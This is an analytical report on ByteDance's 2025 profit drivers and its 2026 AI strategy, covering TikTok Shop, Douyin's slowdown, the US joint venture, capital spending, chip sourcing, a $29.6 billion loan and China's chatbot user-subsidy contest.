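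- **Brazil and Japan** were also new in 2025. GMV in Brazil reportedly grew about 25-fold in the first three months, which says little without a starting figure.

Momentum Works' numbers put TikTok Shop's sales in all markets outside the United States and Southeast Asia at only $3.6 billion combined. If that is right, the launches in Europe, Brazil and Japan had almost no effect on ByteDance's 2025 revenue, though they may matter a great deal later.

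### Was TikTok Shop the main driver?

Gross merchandise value (GMV) measures the total value of sales on a platform, while revenue is what the platform itself earns. If a merchant sells a lipstick on TikTok Shop for $20 and TikTok takes a 10% commission, GMV rises by $20 and TikTok's revenue rises by $2. The sale may still count towards GMV if the buyer returns the lipstick. Bain's *Is Your Brand Ready for TikTok Shop*, for example, includes cancelled, returned and refunded orders in its GMV figures for Southeast Asia.

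At the assumed 10% rate, the insiders' $41 billion increase in GMV would have brought TikTok about $4 billion, a fifth of the $20 billion rise in overseas revenue. The smaller increase in Momentum Works' figures would have brought about $3 billion.

Advertising probably added more. Oberlo's *TikTok Ad Revenue (2020–2027)* puts TikTok's worldwide advertising revenue at $33.1 billion in 2025, up 40.5% from $23.6 billion. That increase of $9.5 billion would be nearly half of the overseas growth, but the 2025 figure is a projection, and Oberlo doesn't name the forecaster. The research firm WARC forecast $32.4 billion, up 24.5%, according to MediaPost's *If Not Banned This Year, TikTok Ad Spend Projected To Hit $30B*. WARC's forecast implies revenue of about $26 billion in 2024 and an increase of $6.4 billion, or a third of the overseas growth.

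TikTok would have had to keep 16% to 23% of the extra GMV in the insiders' figures for commission and fees to match either figure. That is a lot to take from merchants who also pay for the goods, delivery and often an influencer. So if "TikTok Shop" means commission alone, 36Kr's sources were probably wrong to call it the main driver.

But they may also have been counting the advertising that TikTok Shop merchants buy. The merchant who sold the lipstick, for example, might also have paid TikTok $3 for the advertisement that brought in the buyer. TikTok would then earn $5 from the sale, including $3 from advertising that it would not have earned without the shop. If half of the $9.5 billion increase in advertising came from such merchants, TikTok Shop would account for close to $9 billion of the overseas growth, or about 45%.

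ByteDance has treated merchants' advertising as part of e-commerce in China. In April 2025 it moved the team behind Qianchuan, the tool that Douyin merchants use to buy advertisements, from its advertising division to its shopping business, according to 华尔街见闻's *抖音电商上半年GMV增速近20%，继续放缓但优于大盘*, a reprint of a 36Kr article. The team had previously pursued only advertising revenue, but now it had to maximise GMV and advertising together. A month later Qianchuan switched merchants to a type of campaign that targets a product's total sales and does not separate paid viewers from free ones. Any split of revenue between shopping and advertising is therefore partly a matter of choice.

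On these assumptions, the remaining $6 billion to $10 billion of overseas growth would have to come from virtual gifts, subscriptions, other apps and anything the forecasts missed. Neither 36Kr's sources nor The Information's gave ByteDance's own breakdown of overseas revenue, which would show where the growth came from.

### Douyin's shopping business slows

Douyin's GMV grew by 220% in 2022, and its growth has slowed every year since, according to 华尔街见闻. The size of the 2025 slowdown depends on which figure for 2024 growth is right. 华尔街见闻 puts it at 46% and KrASIA's *Douyin reshapes strategy to cut merchant costs as GMV grows* at about 30%, though both figures come from 36Kr's reporting.

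| Period | Growth in Douyin's GMV | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 80% | 华尔街见闻 |
| 2024 | 46%, or about 30% | 华尔街见闻; KrASIA |
| August 2024 to July 2025 | 34% | KrASIA |
| 2025 | nearly 30% | 华尔街见闻 |
| First half of 2026 | nearly 20%, or about 15% | 华尔街见闻; 虎嗅网 |

The totals suggest that "nearly 30%" is slightly too high for 2025. KrASIA puts GMV at 3.5 trillion yuan in 2024 and 华尔街见闻 puts it at 4.4 trillion yuan in 2025, an increase of 26%.

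These figures are consistent with Li's account of a slowdown in the second half of 2025. If GMV grew by 34% in the year to July and by 26% to 30% in calendar 2025, growth was probably weaker in the last months of the year. The evidence isn't strong, because the 34% includes five months of 2024, and in November 2025 DoNews, a Chinese technology site, relayed a report that growth was still above 30%.

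Growth of 26% could still lower the margin, partly because the sales that grew fastest probably earned Douyin the least. KrASIA reports that "shelf-based" sales, in which people search for a product or browse a shop page, rose by 49% in the year to July 2025. Subsidies contributed to that rise. A former employee told 36Kr that Douyin's advertising is closely tied to videos and live broadcasts and has little connection to the shelf. The same person said that, in a controlled test, Douyin's shopping mall produced no additional sales and only drew purchases away from videos and broadcasts. If that result is typical, Douyin was paying to move sales from videos and broadcasts, where merchants buy a lot of advertising, to the shelf, where they buy less.

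Douyin also gave up money to keep merchants. DoNews reports that, by Douyin's own count, measures such as waived commission and cheaper insurance for returns saved merchants more than 25 billion yuan ($3.5 billion) in the first ten months of 2025. That figure doesn't measure how much profit fell, because some of it was revenue Douyin never collected, and Douyin may have given similar help in 2024.

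Douyin's slowdown could have cost it roughly $4 billion in revenue in 2025, and somewhat less in profit. If its GMV had grown by 34% instead of 26%, it would have been about 290 billion yuan higher, and the estimate assumes that Douyin keeps 10% of GMV in commission and merchants' advertising, which is again a guess. The estimated loss is large compared with the gap in ByteDance's second-half profit, which was $2 billion to $6 billion lower than it would have been at the first-half margin. The slowdown could explain much of that gap and leave less to attribute to AI, but it could not explain a fall of $24 billion.

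Despite the slowdown, ByteDance's total revenue from China grew by about 20%. 虎嗅网 says the GMV of local services rose by 50% in 2025 and estimates that advertising grew by 10% to 20%.

In 2026 Douyin found it harder to increase sales, even with larger discounts. During the June shopping festival it offered 300 yuan off purchases of 2,000 yuan, up from 200 yuan the year before, and added coupons for purchases of up to 6,000 yuan. GMV rose by about 19%, against an internal forecast of 24% to 25%, according to 华尔街见闻. A Douyin representative called the information inaccurate but gave no other figures. Sales of beauty products, one of Douyin's most important categories, grew by 14.5% in the first half, down from 24.1% a year earlier, according to a Vogue Business article on 虎嗅网. Douyin depends on merchants buying advertisements, and one cosmetics brand, INTO YOU, said that its return on Douyin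 advertising was falling.

Weak consumer spending is part of the reason. China's retail sales rose by only 1.3% in the first half of 2026, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Total Retail Sales of Consumer Goods in the First Half of 2026*. Douyin is still taking business from its rivals. In October its GMV grew by just 1.7%, while Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall fell by 18.9% and JD.com by 15.4%, according to 中财网's *抖音电商份额升至33.9% 服务出海成新引擎* (2026). A single month is weak evidence, especially in autumn, when platforms change the dates of their biggest sales.

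### The US joint venture

The April sources cited ByteDance's new joint venture in the United States as another reason to expect low margins. ByteDance signed the deal with a group of investors in December 2025 to avoid a US ban on TikTok, and completed it in January 2026. The deal valued TikTok US at around $14 billion, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

The joint venture, TikTok USDS, took over the politically sensitive work of protecting American users' data, reviewing the app's code, deciding what content to remove and retraining the recommendation algorithm on American data. ByteDance keeps 19.9% of the venture, while the investment firm Silver Lake, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX hold 15% each, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. Smaller investors own the rest.

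ByteDance kept revenue-earning operations including e-commerce, advertising and marketing. TikTok's other American companies, which ByteDance wholly owns, run these operations, according to Yicai's *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake*. Gordon adds that ByteDance still owns the algorithm. This may explain the price, which is very low for an app with 200 million American users.

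How the two sides divide the profit is less clear. Gordon cites a Bloomberg report that the joint venture may pay ByteDance a licence fee of up to half of its US profits, which makes sense only if much of that profit goes to the joint venture first. 凤凰网, citing Forbes, also says that ByteDance now has to share income with the joint venture.

Even without a profit-sharing clause, the arrangement could raise ByteDance's costs. Suppose ByteDance spent 80 a year on data security and moderation when it did the work itself, and the joint venture now charges it 100. The joint venture makes a profit of 20, and ByteDance's stake entitles it to about 4 of that. With the same users and sales, ByteDance is about 16 worse off.

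Giving up half of TikTok's US profit would probably have a small effect on the whole group. The two advertising forecasts put TikTok's 2025 US advertising revenue at $9.5 billion and $11.8 billion, and a 10% commission on US GMV would add $1.5 billion. If US revenue was $13 billion and earned the group's average margin of 21%, the profit was about $2.7 billion. Giving up half of that would lower ByteDance's net margin by about 0.7 percentage points.

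None of this could have reduced profit in 2025, because the joint venture did not take over until the financial year had ended. Any gain on the sale also belongs to 2026. The deal could have affected the 2025 accounts only through a write-down, which IFRS requires as soon as a company commits to selling a business for less than its book value. But a unit that handles data security and moderation is unlikely to have had $14 billion of assets, so ByteDance probably had nothing to write down.

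## The case for spending: Liang Rubo's strategy for 2026

Reporters disagreed about how much AI had cost ByteDance in 2025, but the company was planning to spend far more on it in 2026. Liang Rubo made the case for this mostly to his own staff. At the year's first company-wide meeting, on 29 January, he chose "boldly climb the high peaks" (a rough translation of 勇攀高峰) as the theme for 2026, according to 快科技's *字节跳动梁汝波：攀登AI高峰是字节当下最重要的事情* (2026). He told staff that the peak in the short term was the assistant app that ByteDance calls Doubao in China and Dola abroad.

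### A chance that comes every 15 to 20 years

Liang first explained the strategy in public on 23 June, in a video speech to a Volcano Engine conference. He said that AI would have at least as much influence as the personal computer, the web and the mobile internet, according to 财闻's *字节跳动CEO梁汝波：收缩业务宽度，全面聚焦AI，“勇攀AI高峰”成年度关键词* (2026). By 15 September he was saying that AI's peak was "far" higher than those of the other three, according to 财联社's *字节跳动CEO梁汝波：过去50年IT领域共出现四次发展高峰，AI高峰远超前三次* (2026). He added that these peaks come 15 to 20 years apart, so such opportunities are very rare.

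If Liang is right, spending too little is a worse mistake than spending too much. A company can lose its whole business by missing the main technology of its generation. If it buys too many servers, it loses only the part of their price that it can't earn back.

ByteDance's history partly supports him, since the company owes its size to the mobile internet. But the size of an opportunity doesn't determine who will profit from it. ByteDance started five years after the first iPhone, Douyin came four years after that, and both won despite arriving late because they had a better recommendation algorithm. Entering AI late is probably harder, because a newcomer needs an enormous amount of computing power before it has anything to sell.

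Liang has not published a target for the return on this spending. 凤凰网 reports that management told staff at a meeting on 6 August that it wasn't worried about the economic return because the market for large models was big enough, though "revenue is still important". Both can be true if management expects the money to come late, but the statement doesn't give investors a benchmark for judging the spending.

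### Turning computation into intelligence

Liang best summed up the strategy in an email to all staff on 29 June, six days after the conference speech. He wrote that ByteDance's mission, "inspire creativity, enrich life", would stay the same. He added that the company had pursued it by the same method in the eras of recommendation and AI, though it had not stressed this before: "通过计算换智能，通过智能提升创造力和体验" ("exchange computation for intelligence, and use intelligence to improve creativity and experience"). 证券时报's *时隔四年，字节跳动CEO梁汝波再发全员信* quotes the email.

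The comparison with recommendation is good up to a point. Douyin's algorithm also turns computing power into something users value, a better choice of the next video. But ByteDance can test a change to that algorithm on a small group of users and see within days whether they watch more. A larger language model takes months to train, and its effect on revenue may not be clear for years.

For the first half of Liang's phrase, the company needs more computation, or more intelligence from the computation it has. A common rule of thumb for training a language model is:

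**computation ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data**

A model twice as large, trained on twice as much data, therefore takes four times the computation. In *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*, 王 (2026) reported on 5 December on a talk by Zhu Wenjia, who leads work on post-training (the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from raw data). Zhu explained how ByteDance tries to supply that computation. He used almost the same phrase as Liang and called it the underlying logic of large models. He said that a company without ample resources has a chance of reaching the limits of AI only if it computes much more efficiently than others.

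He gave several examples:

- **MegaScale**, the training system that ByteDance built in 2023, put more than 55% of its chips' theoretical capacity to use on the model's own calculations. That was at least 1.3 times as much as the main open-source systems of the time managed, so 10,000 chips did the work of about 13,000.
- **Hyper-Connections**, a design from late 2024, widens the path along which information passes between a model's layers. It made training converge 1.8 times as fast on mixture-of-experts models, which means reaching the same point with about 56% of the training.
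- **Ouro**, a set of small models from 2025, runs the same parameters several times over, which saves memory.

These savings are real, but ByteDance shared much of the work behind them. Zhu said DeepSeek developed Hyper-Connections further and used the result in its V4 model. VeRL, a ByteDance system for post-training, became one of the standard open-source tools. Once rivals have the same methods, the number of chips matters again. The savings also don't reduce the budget, because ByteDance wants to use them to train a larger model.

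Liang also changed how ByteDance judges its managers. The June email added "dare to set high goals" to the company's leadership principles, which count towards promotions and annual reviews. 证券时报 writes that managers may no longer look only at short-term sales and monthly data. Managers now have less reason to expect a reward for protecting this year's margin at the expense of a long-term AI project.

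### What ByteDance is building and what it is dropping

The second half of Liang's phrase is about products. In August he described Doubao as a "thick main line" alongside Douyin, meaning a business large enough to support others, as Douyin supports shopping and local services. On this view, Doubao doesn't need to earn much itself at first, as long as it brings people to services that do.

Selling models to companies is the other priority. Liang said in June that this part of Volcano Engine had become one of ByteDance's basic businesses and that investment in it would be "long-term and firm". He also said that ByteDance would have built good models only if the cloud business could serve its customers well. This is a more demanding test than the number of people using a free app, because companies can compare suppliers and leave.

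In July ByteDance combined Doubao, Volcano Engine and its workplace software, Feishu. According to 钛媒体's *字节跳动CEO梁汝波：豆包、飞书与火山引擎整合后，将加大企业市场投入* (2026), Doubao's work assistant supplies the AI agent, Feishu holds the customer's documents and tools, and Volcano Engine provides the models and computing power. The combination makes sense because an agent is of limited use to a company if it can't access its files. But customers must trust ByteDance with those files, and Liang made customer trust and security one of his personal goals for the year.

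ByteDance is the only major Chinese developer that keeps most of its models closed, 董 writes. Companies mainly use them through ByteDance's own cloud. If ByteDance published the models, other cloud providers could run them and keep the revenue.

To pay for these priorities in money and attention, Liang has been narrowing the rest of the company. The largest sale is that of the games studio Moonton, for more than $6 billion. CnTechPost connects the sale both with the focus on AI and with the need to offset rising chip prices. The proceeds would cover about a fifth of a $30 billion capital budget, or less than a tenth of a $70 billion one, so the sale probably matters more for focus than for funding. (If ByteDance completes the sale in 2026 and makes a gain on it, that gain will raise the year's net profit without any improvement in the continuing business.)

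The cuts extend to AI products. In February ByteDance stopped work on Doubao AI glasses because it couldn't yet make them different enough from competitors' products, DoNews reports. Zhu said the company had also chosen not to invest in any outside developer of general-purpose models. A stake would have been a hedge in case ByteDance's own models fell behind, but management preferred to put all the money into those models.

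### Refusing to train on American models' answers

ByteDance has also ruled out distillation, a cheap way to improve its models. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. If the stronger model shows its reasoning, the developer can copy that too. This costs much less than discovering by trial and error how to produce such answers.

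Zhang Yiming told an internal meeting in July 2026 that ByteDance would not train its models on the outputs of leading American ones, even if it fell behind Chinese competitors in the short term. His remarks are known only through The Information's report, which 董 relays. Zhu confirmed the policy in a December talk and gave two main reasons for it.

The first was that distillation will stop working. Zhu expects models to do more of their reasoning in internal numerical states instead of readable text, which would leave imitators less to copy. Even if this forecast is correct, a company could distil until the method stops working.

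His second reason, which is stronger, is that distillation hides which parts of a developer's own work are good. Suppose two teams build base models that score 50 and 60 on a test, and both models score 80 after the company adds a large amount of distilled data. Management can no longer tell from the finished models which team did better work, and the method that produced the 60 may be lost. Zhu said a few trillion tokens of good distilled data in post-training are enough to have this effect.

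A careful developer could reduce the problem by testing each base model before adding the distilled data. But base models are hard to compare on the tasks that matter most, such as long programming jobs, and a team under pressure to release has little reason to keep fixing a weakness that distillation hides.

ByteDance may have legal reasons too. American AI companies generally forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, and ByteDance still has a large business in the United States to protect. Neither Zhang, in the remarks 董 relays, nor Zhu, in the talk, mentions this.

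Under this policy, ByteDance fell somewhat behind Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek, according to 董, as they released open models over several months in 2026 that came close to the frontier in programming and agent tasks. Zhu conceded that ByteDance was not at the front of this wave and was fairly far behind the leading laboratories. Its employees' use of outside AI tools is some evidence of the gap. More than 20,000 of them use such tools, 凤凰网 reports, and ByteDance reimburses its product and research staff an average of $140 a month for them.

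ByteDance's refusal to distil also increases its need for computing power, because it has to make more of its training data itself. Zhu cited industry guesses that the leading laboratories train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them written by AI. He said a developer might have to generate 1,000 trillion tokens to get 100 trillion usable ones.

ByteDance's models were already processing 180 trillion tokens a day for users in June, so 1,000 trillion tokens is less than six days of that traffic. The comparison understates the work a little, because much of the traffic is text that users send in, which takes less computation to process than text that a model writes. Even so, ByteDance could handle the volume. The harder part is probably producing reasoning good enough to learn from, and finding spare chips for it while also serving customers.

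### From 160 billion yuan to a possible $70 billion

Reports of ByteDance's capital spending for 2026 grew quickly, but they describe different things.

| Reported | Amount for 2026 | Status |
|---|---:|---|
| December 2025 | 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) | Preliminary plan |
| 9 May 2026 | over 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) | Raised plan |
| 27 May 2026 | up to $70 billion | Under discussion |
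| Early September 2026 | up to $70 billion | Still under consideration |

Feng (2026) reported the May increase of at least 25% in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, citing two people familiar with the matter. Bloomberg reported the $70 billion figure less than three weeks later. That is the top of a range DoNews gives as 400 billion to 500 billion yuan, funded partly from 2025 profit.

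Some later coverage treated the discussion as a decision. Asia Tech Review's headline, for example, said ByteDance was raising its spending to $70 billion. 超聚焦's *梁汝波相信AI还是字节人？* (2026), a July column, gives the $70 billion and 200 billion yuan figures in consecutive paragraphs without noting that the first is more than twice the second.

Both reports could be accurate. Feng's sources may have known the approved budget, while Bloomberg's knew what management was considering next. The two figures may also cover different spending, since the 160 billion yuan was for AI alone and the $70 billion may include other equipment or multi-year projects. An approved 2026 budget that listed spending by project would show how the two figures relate.

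ByteDance will probably spend well below $70 billion in 2026. In early September it was still only considering that amount, with a third of the year left. If it spent about $15 billion in the first half, the rate set by the May plan, it would need to spend $55 billion in the second half to reach $70 billion. Few companies could take delivery of that much equipment in six months, and ByteDance can't buy freely from the leading supplier.

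The newest figure is for 2027. 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, cites a report that AI spending could rise to $100 billion that year if economic and business conditions stay good. Because this is only a conditional possibility, it should carry even less weight than the $70 billion.

The difference between these budgets would greatly affect future profit. If the equipment lasts five years, $30 billion of it adds $6 billion a year in depreciation once it is all in use, and $70 billion adds $14 billion, a third of the $42 billion that ByteDance reportedly earned in 2025. Most of this depreciation would come after 2026.

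Even the larger budget is modest by American standards. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, or an average of $181 billion each, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. ByteDance's May plan is a sixth of that average, and $70 billion would be just under two-fifths. Zhu is plainly right that the leading laboratories have more resources. That explains why ByteDance wants to spend more, but it also suggests that the company could double its budget and still be outspent.

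### How much of the increase is higher prices

A bigger budget doesn't necessarily buy more computing power. One of Feng's sources cited rising memory prices and ByteDance's growing commitment to AI as reasons for the May increase. AI servers need a lot of memory, both beside the processors and for storing data.

The effect depends on how much of the budget goes on memory and how far its price has risen:

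**extra cost = original budget × memory's share × price rise**

ByteDance has not published memory's share. Applied to the original 160 billion yuan, the formula gives these amounts for buying exactly the same equipment:

| Memory's share of the budget | Price up 50% | Price up 100% | Price up 150% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 8 billion yuan | 16 billion | 24 billion |
| 20% | 16 billion yuan | 32 billion | 48 billion |
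| 30% | 24 billion yuan | 48 billion | 72 billion |

The May plan added at least 40 billion yuan. If memory made up a fifth of the original budget and its price had doubled, the higher price would account for 32 billion of that, and ByteDance would be getting only slightly more equipment than it had planned in December. The objection is therefore serious for the first increase, and the extra 25% can't be taken as proof of a bolder strategy without knowing how the price of memory changed.

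Rising memory prices are a much weaker explanation for the jump to $70 billion. Even if memory made up 30% of a $30 billion budget, its price would have to rise more than fivefold to add another $40 billion. Only a decision to buy far more could explain most of that increase.

Higher prices also weaken Liang's case, and he hasn't addressed this. If computation costs more, ByteDance gets less intelligence for the same money. ByteDance could wait for prices to fall, but it would then have fewer chips during the years Liang considers most important.

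### Where the chips will come from

ByteDance also has to find chips it is allowed to buy. By May, Washington had approved exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, but Beijing had not yet let Chinese companies import it, Feng reports. The Chinese government wants companies to use domestic chips.

ByteDance was giving Chinese chips a larger share of its budget, partly to meet that demand and partly to protect itself against a change in American policy. The chips' main weakness has been in training large models, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks without failing. Zhu said that ByteDance had used Chinese chips for the initial training of Seed-OSS, a family of open models from 2025. He said only that such chips "may" provide key support for large-scale training in future.

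ByteDance is also designing its own chip. DoNews reported in February that ByteDance's chip team had more than 1,000 people and that the company expected samples of an AI chip called SeedChip by the end of March. It planned to make at least 100,000 in 2026 and eventually up to 350,000 a year. SeedChip is for inference, the work of answering users, which is easier to move to a new chip than training is. Using it for inference would free Nvidia chips for harder work.

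An in-house chip also saves ByteDance from paying Nvidia's profit margin, but it still needs memory, which is in short supply. ByteDance was talking to Samsung about manufacturing the chip and supplying memory for it. According to 董, The Information still described the chip as under development in May, so the volume planned for 2026 may have slipped.

Besides renting Nvidia chips abroad, ByteDance can build its own data centres there. The Decoder lists a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland. The Thai project alone would take up more than four-fifths of the May budget if ByteDance paid for it all in one year. Presumably it will spread the cost over several years or share it with partners. Such large foreign projects could explain some of the gap between the 200 billion yuan and the $70 billion.

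The US could extend its chip restrictions to Chinese companies' foreign operations, including ByteDance's data centres abroad. The Chinese and in-house chips help protect ByteDance against this risk, but they are probably an expensive way to do so at present if they provide less computing power for the same money.

### The $29.6 billion loan

In June ByteDance began talking to banks about borrowing roughly $20 billion. Banks offered more than $30 billion, and by 3 September it had settled on $29.6 billion, 丁 writes, citing Bloomberg. That was its largest loan from outside China and the second-largest dollar loan in Asia in 2026, after SoftBank's $40 billion loan. The banks were still confirming their shares and had not signed by then, according to 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026). 董 described the loan as completed later that month.

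The loan has generous terms. It runs for three years, and ByteDance can extend it to five. ByteDance pays 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing in dollars, compared with 0.85 points on its earlier foreign loans. The smaller margin saves about $50 million a year. If SOFR were 4%, interest would total about $1.4 billion a year, or around 3% of the profit reported for 2025.

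The loan's stated purpose is general corporate use, although Chinese headlines presented it as money for AI. ByteDance could use some of it to buy back shares or repay the $10.8 billion it borrowed in 2024. Repaying all of that debt would leave less than $19 billion of the new loan for other uses.

The banks' enthusiasm is good evidence that ByteDance can repay its debts, and it casts doubt on the idea that its profit really collapsed to $9 billion. But it is poor evidence that the AI spending is wise, because the banks will earn their interest even if the models fail, as long as Douyin and TikTok keep making money.

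Borrowing also lets ByteDance put off a share listing. Its board decided in early May that it had no plans to list in the near future, according to ITBear's *梁汝波首谈字节AI战略*. If profit in the second half of 2026 matches the $20 billion of the first, the year's profit, the loan and the Moonton sale will add up to about $76 billion. This is a rough measure, because profit is not the same as cash and ByteDance has also offered to spend up to $6 billion on buybacks. But it means the company could probably pay for $70 billion of spending in 2026. It could not do so again in 2027, let alone spend $100 billion, without much higher profit or another very large loan.

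## The case against: a costly contest for AI users in China

ByteDance's management told staff in August that the market for large models was big enough for it not to worry about the return. One objection is that a big market can still be a bad business if every company in it gives the product away. Semafor made this point briefly in April 2026, writing that Chinese technology companies had put more emphasis on adding users than on making money. It cited the Lunar New Year holiday that February, when several of them paid people to try their chatbots.

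### What a free user costs

An extra Douyin viewer costs ByteDance little and brings in advertising revenue, whereas an extra user of a free chatbot brings in little or nothing and requires the company to process tokens for every question. Popularity can therefore be a problem for a chatbot company. When Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, monthly users of its Kimi chatbot rose by 62% to 42 million, according to *AI App月报* (杜 and 罗, 2026). Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new paid subscriptions from consumers on 19 July.

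Users also switch easily. 李 (2026) writes in *3大巨头、19款应用，争抢AI时代的第一张船票* that a better model or a burst of advertising is enough to change the ranking of the apps. Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026) describes Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver who tried Alibaba's Qwen in February because it was giving away milk tea, then went back to Doubao after he got his tea.

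When a company gives away tea, its rivals can offer giveaways of their own or risk losing users. If every company offers giveaways, they all spend money, but their market shares may hardly change.

Suppose a company gives each new user 25 yuan and a quarter of them stay after the promotion. Each lasting user has then cost 100 yuan. If that user stays for 20 months, the company must earn 5 yuan a month from them to recover the giveaway.

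ByteDance also has to pay for the computing. Doubao's users opened it 72 times each in September 2026, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile cited in 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (2026). If each use takes 5,000 tokens, including the earlier conversation, which the model has to process again, that makes 360,000 tokens per user a month. At the late-2025 price Gordon gives for ByteDance's basic model, 2.6 yuan per million tokens, this would cost about 1 yuan.

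**revenue needed per month = giveaway ÷ share who stay ÷ months they stay + monthly cost of serving**

| Yuan per user per month | Recovering the giveaway | Serving the user | Revenue needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A quarter stay, for 20 months | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Only an eighth stay | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| A quarter stay, but for only 5 months | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Each use takes 20 times as many tokens | 5 | 20 | 25 |

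Six yuan is less than a dollar, and advertising might cover it. But if the app carries no advertising and only 5% of users pay, each paying user would have to pay 120 yuan a month to cover the cost. The 2.6 yuan is the price ByteDance charges. Its cost may be lower, if it makes a profit at that price, or higher, if it is selling at a loss to undercut its rivals.

The last row probably matters most for ByteDance, because AI agents that write software or do research use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. Doubao had 419 million monthly users in September. If each cost 1 yuan a month to serve, the total would be about 5 billion yuan ($0.7 billion) a year, which ByteDance could easily afford. At 20 yuan each, it would be 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion). That is a third of the $42 billion profit that The Information reported for 2025, and more than the $9 billion that Lv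 estimated in April. Sinolytics, a consultancy, links the growth in token use to Doubao's move towards paid plans.

### The Lunar New Year campaigns

The giveaways of early 2026 escalated within days. On 25 January Baidu announced that it would give users of its Ernie assistant 500 million yuan in cash, and Tencent announced 1 billion yuan for Yuanbao, according to Caixin's *China’s AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes* (2026). Eight days later Alibaba pledged 3 billion yuan for Qwen, according to Reuters' *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push* (2026). ByteDance announced its giveaway last, on 10 February. It offered Doubao users cash and more than 100,000 prizes, to coincide with the televised Spring Festival Gala on 16 February, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026). The prizes included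 robots and cars that ran Doubao's models, so they also advertised Volcano Engine's products.

The four companies spent more than they had pledged. Morgan Stanley estimated their total spending at over 8 billion yuan, according to Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026).

| App | Estimated cost of the giveaway | Daily users before | Daily users at the peak |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 1.5 billion yuan for prizes, far more in total | 84 million | 144.5 million |
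| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5 billion yuan | 17 million | 73.5 million |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 1 billion yuan | 7 million | 40.5 million |
| Ernie (Baidu) | 500 million yuan | not given | 0.8 million |

Alibaba's figure is 200 million orders multiplied by a 25-yuan coupon. It exceeds the pledge because Alibaba kept extending the offer, eventually to 3 March.

Some of the user numbers are doubtful. Tencent said that Yuanbao passed 50 million daily users, about 10 million more than the peak in Morgan Stanley's figures. Baidu said that Ernie's monthly users had quadrupled by 10 February, according to Caixin's *China’s Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026), while Morgan Stanley's figures show its daily users falling all year. The two companies may be counting different things because, as Asia Society notes, Baidu's assistant is built into its search app. Nomura's *2026年2月应用月度追踪* (2026) gives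 Qwen only 5.7 million daily users in January, a third of Morgan Stanley's starting figure.

The time people spent in the apps suggests that many had come for the giveaways. Average daily use of Qwen fell from 6.3 minutes to 3 during the campaign, because people ordering free drinks didn't stay to chat. Use fell by about a third on Yuanbao and by only 15% on Doubao, from 10.2 minutes to 8.7.

After the holiday, Yuanbao lost almost all of the daily users it had gained. Baidu's downloads surged only briefly, according to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance comes out on top in China's Lunar New Year battle* (2026). Doubao fell from its peak but settled above its earlier level. Qwen also stayed well above its starting point, though its coupons were still valid when Morgan Stanley checked.

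On 14 February, halfway through all this, China's market regulator summoned seven platform companies and warned them against "excessive competition", Caixin reports.

### User numbers up to late 2026

Two research firms, Xsignal and QuestMobile, publish monthly user figures. Xsignal's are higher for Doubao, at least partly because it also counts people who use the website, so the two series can't be combined.

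| Million monthly users, 2026 | Xsignal, January | Xsignal, February | Xsignal, June | Xsignal, August | QuestMobile, March | QuestMobile, September |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Doubao | about 330 | – | 528 | 553 | 345 | 419 |
| Qwen | 72 | 322 | about 207 | 175 | 166 | 158 |
| Yuanbao | – | about 130 | 79 | 68 | – | 37 |

The Xsignal figures come from *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) and *AI应用月报* (杜, 罗 and 任, 2026). The approximate ones are calculated from the growth rates in the coverage. The QuestMobile figures come from *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首* (新浪网, 2026) and from 李.

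Qwen lost almost half of its February users by August but still had about 100 million more than in January. If the whole gain was due to the coupons, Alibaba paid roughly 50 yuan for each additional user. That is a reasonable price if those users stay and use the app, but so far they don't use it much. QuestMobile puts Qwen at fewer than 20 uses per person in September, against 72 for Doubao and 38.7 for Yuanbao. Multiplying by the number of users gives about 30 billion uses of Doubao that month and at most 3 billion of Qwen. Doubao's lead and its computing bill are therefore both much larger than the monthly user counts suggest.

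Tencent seems to have got much worse value for its billion yuan. Caixin reported that Yuanbao had nearly 33 million monthly users in September 2025, and QuestMobile put the number at 37 million a year later. If the two figures are comparable, Tencent gained about 4 million lasting users at well over 200 yuan each, and some of them would have come anyway. Tencent has since concentrated on WorkBuddy, its AI agent for office work.

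Doubao gained about 170 million users between January and March, according to Xsignal. Dividing the prize money by that gain gives 9 yuan per user. This understates the cost of gaining each user, because the prizes were only part of the spending and Doubao was probably growing already.

DeepSeek's popularity suggests that giveaways may not have been necessary. It wasn't one of the four companies in Morgan Stanley's estimate, yet it had 123 million monthly users in September. They spent 137 minutes each in the app that month, slightly more than Doubao's users did. Between June and September, uses per person rose by 5.8% at DeepSeek and fell by 6.1% at Doubao. QuestMobile concludes that the competition to be the app people open first is nearly over, and 杜 and 罗 think the holiday may have been the last big round of subsidies.

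### What ByteDance spent on Doubao in 2025

All four campaigns took place in 2026, so they can't have lowered ByteDance's profit in 2025. Even if ByteDance paid for its place in the gala before the end of December, companies normally record such a payment as an asset until the event happens. Semafor's example shows how these companies compete but doesn't help explain the fall it reported.

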